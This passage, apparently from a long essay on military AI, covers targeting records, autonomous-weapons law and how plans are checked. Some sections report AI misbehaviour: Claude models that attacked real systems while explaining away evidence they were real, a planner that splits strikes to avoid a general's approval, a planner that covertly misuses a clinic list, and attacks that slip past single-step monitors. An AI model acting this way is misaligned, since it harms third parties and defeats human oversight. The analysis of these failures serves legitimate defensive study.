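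Often the missing fact is in someone else's records. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an office in which a research department's software agent logs a bug fix for a secret project. The marketing department's agent reads the log and, having no record that the project's name is confidential, includes the name in an email to customers. Each agent complied with the rules, given the information it had. In the paper's simulated workflows of this kind, eight leading language models broke company rules at rates from 14 to 98 percent. A better check inside the marketing department would not have helped, because it would have used the same incomplete records.

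### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article relies largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

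The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. In 2019 a US analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that the building came up for review again in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

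The site therefore still counted as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and coordinating operations. It was among the recommended targets for the first day. A filter that used the same database would have allowed the strike, however carefully lawyers had written its rules, and so would a second filter that used that database.

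Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Since the strike, the company has added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

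The officials also blamed haste and staff cuts. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had postponed a separate intelligence review. The public accounts don't show how much Maven's output influenced the choice of this site, or whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake. They also conflict on the images. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff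 used pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. Pictures from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the images were older than that or nobody looked at them closely.

People make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors.

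The best available remedy is to make target records expire automatically. After, say, 60 days, the filter would treat the building's use as unknown and refer the target to an analyst with recent images. The analyst needs these because someone who reads only the old record will probably approve the old target. Renewing a record must also require a new check of the site, or a routine review will reset the date without correcting the error.

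At 20 minutes each, such checks on 1,000 targets take about 333 hours, or 42 analysts working an eight-hour shift. A force that chooses the day it attacks can arrange this, but it is much harder for a force already under fire.

### Exercises on real systems

Software can also act on a wrong description of its surroundings even when plenty of evidence contradicts it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the AI company's Claude models broke into the computers of real organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In this first account, published in July, the company attributed the break-ins mainly to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation.

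In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and revised that judgement. The models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real, but they tended to explain it away in their reasoning. In the most serious case, researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious one, because it would have wrongly classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. A filter therefore needs facts from a source the planner doesn't write. A physical limit is better still where possible. The company believes that cutting the internet connection as intended would have prevented all the incidents. The instructions also never stated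 which systems the models could attack, so the software had no defined authorised action space.

### Terms that no list can settle

Even with better records, two officers can agree on the facts and disagree about whether an attack is proportionate, because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

The advantage of one strike can also depend on the rest of the plan. Suppose a plan calls for bombing three bridges to trap an armoured brigade, which will escape if even one bridge survives. The staff expects each strike to kill two civilians, and a commander might judge that six expected deaths are not excessive for trapping the brigade. Then, after the first strike, cloud rules out an attack on the third bridge. The second strike has the same target and weapon as before and is still expected to kill two civilians, but it would now achieve almost nothing,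 so a lawyer would have good reason to call it excessive.

A list of approved strikes would miss this change, but the plan could include a condition that allows bombing the second bridge only while the third is still within reach. The software can check that condition by itself, but it can't decide whether six deaths were acceptable. Designers could set a maximum number of deaths, but choosing the maximum would involve the same judgement and make it harder to see. Numbers are better used to decide who has to judge. For instance, the software could refer any plan with expected civilian deaths to a commander and a legal adviser, and handle the rest automatically. This still relies on the estimate of deaths, which a wrong record can reduce to zero.

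The duty to verify targets also involves judgement. According to the Los Angeles Times, UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school at Minab was a military target. How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. If planning software lets a staff prepare its target list in minutes, the staff can use the hours saved to check those targets or to add more.

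Soldiers often have only seconds to judge hostile intent, and few of the people they meet are attackers. Suppose 10,000 cars approach a checkpoint and 10 of them carry attackers. A program that flags 95 percent of the cars with attackers and 2 percent of the rest will flag about 9.5 cars with attackers and 200 without. A flag justifies a closer look, but firing on every flagged car would kill about 21 innocent drivers for each car of attackers stopped.

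There may be no time to refer such a case up the chain of command. The software can take only actions that are permitted whether or not the driver is hostile, such as lowering a barrier, signalling, or warning troops to take cover. The decision to fire then stays with the soldier at the checkpoint, who can see the driver but may still misjudge whether the driver is hostile.

### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

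A planner can have the right facts and clear rules and still produce a plan that the people who wrote the rules would reject. Suppose a general must approve any strike expected to kill more than ten civilians, and the planner loses points for waiting. It will tend to replace a strike expected to kill twelve with two strikes expected to kill six each, because the split plan avoids the wait and scores better. This can happen even if nobody programmed it to evade the general.

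A no-strike list may protect a town's waterworks but not the electrical substation that powers the pumps. Destroying the substation would cut off the town's water without striking anything on the list.

Designers can write such rules about results instead of single actions. One rule might add up the expected deaths from all strikes on the same objective, and another might require the water to keep running. Like the cap on radio traffic, these rules apply to whole plans, and they stop the two evasions above. However, the simulator must now include the pumps, and the planner may still exploit the rules' wording. If the first rule adds up deaths over a single day, for example, the planner may gain by scheduling the second strike after midnight. Rewriting a rule can leave a new gap, as Eurisko's second victory showed. An officer who asks what the rule is for can reject the midnight strike without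 waiting for a new rule.

Even an officer who understands the purpose may be unable to see a violation in a single plan. Suppose an aid agency gives the battalion a list of its clinics so that patrols can avoid them, and the battalion agrees to use the list for nothing else. The planner learns in training that enemy units tend to camp within a day's walk of a clinic, and it sends patrols to those areas. Every patrol stays well away from the clinics and uses permitted roads, so nothing in the plan shows that the list was used to find the enemy.

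Pandey and colleagues prove that no check on single plans can deal with this reliably. Adapted to the clinics, their rule compares two runs of the planner, t and t′. Let u(t) be the information that the planner may use in run t, including which routes pass too close to a clinic. Let o(t) be the patrols it orders. The rule is

if u(t) = u(t′), then o(t) = o(t′).

The patrols should change only if something the planner may use has changed. This rule compares runs, so a single run on its own always satisfies it. A monitor that checks one run at a time can therefore avoid false alarms only by never raising an alarm.

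The researchers also tested nine language models as judges. The models approved almost every action in a pair of runs that together formed a violation when they saw the actions one at a time, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs together. None of the six guard systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs in this way.

A military staff is well placed to run this test because it can rerun a planner as often as it likes before anyone moves. It would keep the military facts the same and swap in a false list of clinics that rules out the same routes. If the planned patrols change, the planner is using the list for something other than ruling out routes. The test takes longer when the planner uses a mixed strategy, because its patrols vary from run to run anyway. The staff then has to compare how often each route comes up under the two lists, and detecting a small difference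 may take thousands of runs.

Before running the test, somebody has to decide what counts as permitted use, and Pandey and colleagues say this can take substantial human judgement. For example, if the battalion wants to plan its own evacuation route around the clinics, an officer has to decide whether that counts as keeping away from them or as using the list for a second purpose.

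## How much of a tactic a commander must be able to foresee

Even if a staff writes good rules, keeps its records current and reruns its planner for days, the commander may not know what the software will do during the operation. Some critics think this makes the software unacceptable. The people who order an attack must judge beforehand whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Commanders can't make those judgements about a system if they can't foresee what it will do, however firmly its limits hold. It also seems unfair to punish someone for a strike they couldn't have expected, so nobody might be to blame for a wrongful killing.

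The ICRC has pressed this concern since May 2021, when it recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the fuller legal argument. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description, such as the radar signature of a type of tank. The user doesn't choose the particular target, and usually won't know exactly when or where the strike will come.

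The ICRC concludes that, when activating the weapon, the user must judge every strike it could make across the whole area and period in which it is active. If the user can't understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, the ICRC considers its use "tantamount to blind firing".

### What there is to foresee

People in this debate use "unpredictable" to mean different things. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes "significant ambiguity" about what makes an intelligent system predictable or understandable. The study it announced, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), separates the demand that AI do what people expect from the demand that its reasons be intelligible. A system can meet either demand alone. A coin toss is easy to understand but impossible to predict, while a neural network might recommend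 the same formation every night for reasons nobody can work out.

For a commander, it helps to ask four questions:

- Can I predict the exact manoeuvre, meaning the route, the turn or the moment?
- Can I predict the range of effects, meaning who and what might be harmed, where and when?
- Do I understand why the system made its choice?
- Can the enemy predict it?

The legal judgements depend mainly on the range of effects. Let F be the set of results that a commander can reasonably foresee as possible on activating a weapon, and let L be the set of results that would be lawful. The ICRC's test is then roughly

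F ⊆ L,

which means that every result in F must also be in L. The number of results in F matters less than what they are. A patrol with 1,000 possible schedules passes if all of them are harmless. A missile aimed at a building that may be a barracks or a school has only two possible results, and it fails.

### A patrol, a missile and a drone that hunts

| | Exact manoeuvre | Range of effects | Reason for the choice | Can the enemy predict it? |
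|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol route drawn at random | Unknown until the draw | Known | A draw with set odds | No |
| Missile that plans its own path | Unknown | Known, if its corridor and arrival time have limits | Partly known | Not easily |
| Drone that picks its own targets | Unknown | Known only under tight limits | Often unknown | Possibly |

Suppose a program draws each night's patrol near the bridge from twelve approved routes, much as the Coast Guard's program did in Boston. The commander can check all twelve in advance, and the soldiers on patrol still decide whether to shoot. If an unarmed drone flew the route instead, it would fall outside the main US policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

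Suppose an officer selects a fuel depot as the target, and a missile finds its own way there around the enemy's radars. The ICRC does not count the missile as an autonomous weapon, because only its navigation is autonomous. Under the directive it is semi-autonomous, because an operator chose the target.

The missile's flight path can still change the effects of the strike. If the missile leaves at 7:20 and its route may take 20 to 50 minutes, it could arrive at 7:40, when two night guards are at the depot, or at 8:10, ten minutes after forty civilian workers start their shift. A commander who weighed only the harm to the two guards has not assessed the later strike. The commander could set a latest arrival time of 7:55, or judge the attack as though the workers will be there. The missile also has to stay within a corridor that avoids the neighbouring country. Within those limits, the commander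 doesn't need to know which turns the missile will take.

When a drone hunts for troop carriers, the commander does not know in advance which ones it will attack. The directive distinguishes this from choosing a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after one tank column, but autonomous if it may attack any tank of a certain model.

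The ICRC also distinguishes targets by how stable their legal status is. An enemy warship is a military objective by its nature, but a requisitioned civilian truck is one only while it serves the enemy's military effort, and an hour later it may be carrying a family. A soldier's status can change in seconds through injury or surrender, and a sensor may mistake a gesture of surrender for raising a weapon. The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, in places where no civilians are present, with further limits on area, duration and scale.

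A rough calculation shows why area and duration matter so much. Suppose the drone comes across 0.1 civilian vehicles resembling troop carriers per square kilometre per hour, and attacks 2 percent of them by mistake. Over an area of A square kilometres and a period of T hours, the expected number of wrongful strikes is

0.02 × 0.1 × A × T.

For 4 square kilometres and half an hour, this is 0.004, or about one in 250 missions. For 100 square kilometres and twelve hours, it is an average of 2.4 per mission. The software is the same in both cases, so the commander can't learn the difference by studying only the software.

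The enemy may also predict such a drone better than its owner does. Someone who captures one can experiment until they know what sets it off, then use decoys or make something else look like a carrier on radar, surprising an owner who has not thought of that trick. A random draw hides the choice from the enemy, but the commander still knows all the options. With an opaque target-picker, the enemy may be able to predict the choice while the commander does not know what the drone might attack.

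### When the reasons matter

A commander who knows the range of a system's possible effects may not need to understand its reasons. For example, a drone that can fire only at incoming missiles over empty sea may put no civilians at risk, even if nobody understands how it chooses its shots.

In less controlled places, though, people often need to know why a system acts as it does to work out the range of effects. Suppose engineers trained the hunting drone on pictures of enemy carriers that had driven across fields, and it learned to look for mud on the wheels. It performs perfectly in dry weather, when only the carriers leave the road. After a night of rain, every farm vehicle in the valley has muddy wheels, and the drone mistakes them for carriers. An engineer who knew about the mud would have foreseen this, but a commander who knew only the success rate would not. Whether some tricks are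 lawful also depends on the reasons behind them, as with the armoured vehicle that learned to stop and turn its gun away.

In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the campaign group Article 36 argues for a legal requirement that people be able to explain how such a weapon functions. This would prohibit some designs, give national weapons reviewers something to examine, and make it easier to hold people to account after the others are used.

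The Pentagon's directive also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree that depends on the consequences of a mistake. The ICRC would instead ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently explain. The ban makes more sense for a weapon that moves among civilians than for a defensive gun over empty sea, where the directive's sliding scale is more sensible.

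### Acceptable risk and appropriate judgement

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, after which it can operate autonomously, without a person approving every shot.

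The phrase dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous when it rewrote the directive, and CNAS (2023) noted that it had been a centrepiece of the US position at the UN. "Appropriate" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever reviews the weapon, but the directive is more definite about the range of effects. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need.

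The directive and the ICRC disagree most clearly about risk. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the force still meets its objectives, and its drafters specified that this does not mean never engaging targets. The ICRC wants the user to ensure that every possible strike will comply with the law.

In practice the gap may be smaller than that sounds, because the ICRC asks users to account only for changes they can reasonably foresee. The drone that makes 2.4 wrongful strikes per mission should fail both tests. The tests may give different results for the drone that makes a mistake in one mission out of 250. The ICRC calls activating such a weapon an indiscriminate attack if its user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, and lawyers could argue over whether a 1 in 250 chance meets that standard. Under the directive, officials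 would ask whether the military gain justified the risk.

The ICRC makes a weaker argument when it says that some learning swarms are probably indiscriminate because people can forecast their behaviour only as probabilities. Commanders already have to judge proportionality from the harm they expect, and artillery shells can also miss their targets. The ICRC's argument about where the probabilities come from is stronger, because they depend on the conditions that the designers anticipated, and the enemy will try to create different ones.

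US policy is also changing. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit human judgement over force. The Pentagon has already written in its revised targeting doctrine that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It added that this needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them. Provisions in the annual US defence bill would write human judgement into law but do not specify what it would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

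### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The talks are deadlocked, but governments agree on some points. Their expert group affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to using such weapons lawfully. On 4 September 2026 it adopted by consensus a report on what an international instrument might contain, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The experts left open whether that instrument would be binding.

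In October, 163 states voted at the General Assembly for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the treaty's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

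The conference ran through its last night and ended on 21 November without that mandate. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported a protocol or would accept one. But the parties decide by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block the mandate. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and asked the expert group to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

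Opponents of a treaty have a case. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, so blind firing is illegal with or without a new protocol. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) mentions that these weapons could also keep working where the enemy jams communications. A rule requiring approval for each strike would remove that advantage. However, the general law doesn't say how large an area or how long a period is too much for a weapon that finds targets on its own, so two governments can both promise to obey it while one sends a drone out for half an hour and the other sends the same drone out for twelve hours.

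### Who answers for a surprise

Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I applies this doctrine to superiors who knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and who failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it.

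This doctrine doesn't fit software well, because it assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime, and a program can't. The commander's responsibility therefore has to rest on their own decision to activate the weapon. The ICRC says the attack also starts at activation, since nobody makes a legal judgement after that.

Suppose the hunting drone destroys an ambulance. If the commander knew that it confused ambulances with troop carriers and launched it anyway, blame is fairly easy to assign. If the commander had no idea what might trigger a strike and never asked, the ICRC would call the launch an indiscriminate attack, so ignorance is no excuse. But if the commander had good test results and clear roads, and a rare fault caused the strike, he or she has probably committed no crime, though the state might still owe compensation.

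It would be unfair to punish a commander for something nobody could have foreseen, but a commander can still be at fault for launching a weapon whose behavior nobody can foresee. A gap in responsibility remains when the engineers, the testers and the commander each make a small mistake that looks reasonable. Human Rights Watch lists the erosion of accountability among the dangers of these weapons, and such mistakes could cause it without anyone intending it.

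Declaring commanders accountable does not help them foresee a strike. According to the summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the June memorandum makes commanders at every level personally accountable, but for duties concerning censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance. Even a broader clause would only establish who is to blame for a strike.

### Subordinates surprise their commanders too

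A common-sense reply is that commanders have never foreseen everything. A battalion commander who sends a company to secure a crossing doesn't know which ditch it will use or whether its captain will take the ford or the bridge. If the commander's intent lets a captain improvise, perhaps software may improvise too, provided its effects stay within limits.

The comparison between software and a human captain holds for the exact manoeuvre. Neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon asks a commander to predict each turn, and a commander who insisted on it could not use good captains or good software. The comparison holds even better for software that only recommends plans. The ICRC's paper leaves such tools aside, and the Pentagon's directive does not cover systems that aren't weapons. The commander can read a recommended plan before anyone moves, including every option if the plan chooses among several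 at random, and can still reject it if it is surprising, unless plans arrive faster than anyone can read them. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new official definition.

In some ways software is more dependable than a human subordinate. A frightened or vengeful soldier can shoot a prisoner against orders, but a program can't take an option that its action mask removes. A staff can also test a program on the same simulated night a thousand times, which would be impractical with a human officer.

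The comparison fails at the moment of attack. A captain who finds the bridge full of refugees has a personal legal duty not to fire on them, even if no order mentions refugees. The commander can therefore give the captain wide limits that include some unlawful actions, and rely on the captain to avoid them. With an autonomous weapon, there is no second person at the scene to refuse, so the limits themselves must exclude everything a conscientious captain would have refused to do, unless an operator is watching with enough time to intervene.

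Commanders can also guess what mistakes people will make, because they have been tired, scared and overconfident themselves and know which of their lieutenants tend to rush. That experience is little help with a program that wins a dogfight on one graphics processor and loses it on another. Asking the program for its reasons may not help much either, since Anthropic's models explained away the evidence that their targets were real in their written reasoning.

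This problem is worse when many drones run the same software. Suppose forty soldiers each have a 1 percent chance of mistaking a certain truck for a troop carrier, and their mistakes are independent. There is a 33 percent chance that at least one of them makes the mistake, but almost no chance that all forty do. If forty drones run identical software and receive nearly identical pictures, they may all be right 99 times in 100 and all be wrong once. The average number of mistakes is 0.4 in both cases, but a commander can plan around one confused soldier, whereas forty drones making the same mistake could destroy an entire relief convoy.

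Bounded effects are therefore enough only if the bounds would keep the attack lawful with nobody there to correct it. Over open sea, that may take little more than limits on the attack's area and duration. At the river, the hunting drones would have to return before the relief convoy arrives by road at dawn, even if some of the enemy's carriers remain.

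## How plans and systems are checked against the rules

At 10 p.m., the battalion's planning software recommends the trucks again, this time as part of a full plan. Six trucks with no cargo will cross at the ford and drive up and down the wrong bank with their headlights on from 2 a.m. Twenty minutes later, a jammer will block the defenders' radios. When the defenders' reserve heads for the lights, two companies will take the bridge, and the relief convoy will cross before dawn.

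The battalion has six ways to check this plan. The staff can screen it, the legal adviser can read it, and a hostile team can attack it in a second simulator. Engineers can prove that the software obeys certain rules, and a monitor can watch it during the operation. The commander has to approve the plan and can stop it.

### Staff screening

Under US Army doctrine, staffs should screen each course of action before wargaming it. A course of action is feasible if the force has the time, space and resources to carry it out. It is acceptable if it gains enough to justify the losses and risk, and complete if it covers the whole mission. It must also fit the commander's intent.

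The staff finds three faults in the truck plan. The software's map doesn't show that rain has raised the river, and the supply officer thinks only four of the six trucks can get through the ford. The plan has no route home for the drivers. The intelligence officer expects the defenders to shell the lights, so the commander will have to decide whether the feint is worth the danger to the drivers. The staff cuts the number of trucks to four and adds a route home. It then has to run the simulation again, because the software estimated the plan's chances with six trucks.

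Officers screen a plan by comparing it with what they already know, which works less well for tactics they have never seen than for familiar problems such as a swollen river. Officers once rated plans from the Army tool CADET almost as highly as human plans, although CADET never compared alternative enemy moves.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared machine-made plans with human ones in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and a military software team build planning tools in Las Vegas, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, test them. A larger version called MASH combined tools from the first three experiments.

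| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality of the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions against a target | Seven times faster with software | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Software under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build whole courses of action | Software under 1 minute, people about 19 | Best software 97% viable, people 48% |
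| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks together | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and courses of action | No figure given | No figure given |

The evidence is firmer on speed than on quality, where it is more mixed, because all three experiments in 2025 found a large gain in speed. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who worked on them, summarised the speed results in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*.

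The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software in DASH 2 produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, was more cautious. He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to generate three. But not all of the software's options were completely viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense (2025) describes the errors as subtle, which makes them easy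 to miss in a hurry.

These accounts are compatible if people made mistakes at a rate similar to the software's. Even then, software that produces 30 times as many options also produces about 30 times as many bad ones, and somebody has to find them.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force release, reports that in DASH 3 the best software scored 97 percent for plan viability, while the typical human result was 48 percent. The release does not give the other tools' results, the number of plans or the method for judging viability. The simulation could not fully include bad weather, so organisers added it by hand through events such as airfield closures. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 also involved weather. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the comparison between people and machines had many caveats.

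A viable plan can still violate the rules of engagement. Ohlund said the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes, but he didn't mention rules of engagement. Even if 97 percent of plans are viable, a batch of ten has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one that isn't, assuming faults occur independently.

The 2026 experiments came closer to the battalion's problem. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), one captain said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour before it had the software. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reported in July that the data analysis was still under way.

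According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the July experiment focused on game theory, and its scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement. Such changes are a demanding test for a planner whose training assumed fixed rules. The release does not include the number of plans that stayed within the new rules, the figure a legal adviser would most want.

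### The legal adviser

Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to help commanders apply the law. The commander, not the adviser, decides whether to approve the plan and is responsible for that decision.

The battalion's adviser first checks whether anyone has authorised jamming, then asks which frequencies the jammer will cover and learns that the village ambulance uses one of them. The software had treated jamming as harmless because its simulation contained no ambulance. The signals officer narrows the jamming to leave that frequency clear.

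The adviser also has to know why the trucks are expected to draw the reserve away, because a feint that relies on the defenders sparing a relief convoy may be perfidy. The plan lists only movements, so the adviser asks the engineers to run it against simulated defenders who never spare relief convoys. The reserve still moves and the attack still succeeds, which is good evidence that the plan doesn't depend on the defenders mistaking the trucks for a convoy. Real defenders might still make that mistake, so the adviser recommends sending the trucks by a road that no aid convoy uses.

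A legal review depends on the facts the staff supplies. An adviser working from the same database as the planner would have found the school at Minab listed as a military site. Advisers can ask how old a record is and where it came from, but they seldom have the means to check the site themselves.

### Replay against a hostile team

Next, the engineers run the plan in a simulator that a different team built. If the first simulator exaggerates how far headlights carry through mist, the plan should do worse in the second. Both teams may still have used the same faulty map or the same theory of how frightened soldiers behave.

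An opposing team then plays the defenders and tries to make the plan fail. It should play some rounds without seeing the plan and others with a copy. If the attack succeeds in 16 of 20 rounds when the team doesn't know the plan, but in only 5 of 20 when it does, the plan depends heavily on secrecy. It might still be the best choice for a single attack, but the commander would be unwise to use it twice, or to use it at all after a leak.

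The hostile team can also attack the planning software, for instance by feeding it false reports. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, recommend attacking the whole system as well as its parts. They cite an experiment in which two AI models each complied with fewer than 3 percent of harmful requests, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43 percent of the time. The experiment did not test a military planner, but many planning tools also pass work between several models.

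Engineers can also replay a run to find out why the software made a particular recommendation. They record every message, database answer and model output during the original run, then feed the recordings back in, changing one answer at a time to find which one led to the recommendation. The replay reproduces only what was recorded, so it can't show how the software would behave with live data.

### Proving a stated property

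Replays test only a sample of possible situations, so even a thousand of them can miss a rare failure. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that covers every case in a model. Proving anything useful about a large neural network is hard, so engineers often prove properties of a small program that limits what the network can do.

Suppose the battalion also uses a driverless scout car near the closed border. Its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, so at a speed of v metres per second it needs v²/10 metres to stop. Let d be its distance from the border in metres. A small program lets the car drive towards the border at speed v for the next second only if

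d − v ≥ v²/10.

Otherwise the car brakes. After each permitted second, the car still has at least v²/10 metres left, which is enough to stop. If it starts with enough room, the same argument applies to every later second, so it never crosses the border, whatever the learned software asks for. (For simplicity, the car can speed up instantly.)

The proof can be mathematically correct and still fail if its assumptions about the brakes, the map or the measured distance are wrong. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop on a dry road. On mud, where it might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres. If it started braking 40 metres from the border, it could end up 60 metres inside the neighbouring country.

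A proof also requires an exact statement of the property to be proved. Richard and colleagues point out that a mission goal in ordinary language is much less specific than anything engineers can prove. Proof works much better for a rule like "never cross this line" than for one like "act within the commander's intent". They also describe designs in which engineers do the slow work of verifying a set of permissions before the operation, so that the software only has to compare each proposed action with that set.

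### A monitor that remembers

A runtime monitor checks the system during the operation. A runtime enforcer also corrects it, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper's example is a care robot, but the form of its rules would suit a military order. Each rule has a default followed by exceptions, and the last exception that applies takes priority. At the river, the default might be to signal an approaching vehicle to stop. The first exception might be that the soldiers let an ambulance through, and the second that they defend themselves if any vehicle, even an ambulance, opens fire.

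Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a monitor for rules that depend on several kinds of evidence. The lead author also worked on the study of drones that assembled a forbidden intelligence profile. In the new example, a language-model agent arranges a medical evacuation flight in four steps:

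1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft and receives it.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which a protected medical flight may take.
3. It amends the load. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the accompanying text mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each request would pass a check on its own, but together they would put ammunition on an aircraft marked with a protective medical emblem. To catch this, the monitor has to track the aircraft's location, keep a record that it received the marking, and check the text about its load. This rule applies only once the aircraft has crossed the line, so the monitor doesn't block lawful flights that stay behind it.

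The monitor tries each request on a copy of the mission's records and allows the real action only if the result is acceptable. It can therefore refuse the crossing before the aircraft leaves. It also records which rule and evidence led to the refusal.

The monitor searches for suspicious text using a fixed list of words, so a match is only a reason for suspicion. Because some evidence is uncertain in this way, each check has four possible results: the rule is satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The monitor acts on the worst result from all the checks. Commanders can set it to refuse presumed violations or refer them to an officer.

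Kekatos and colleagues tested the monitor on nine attacks and nine legitimate missions:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate missions with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Location, history or text alone | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Best pair | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
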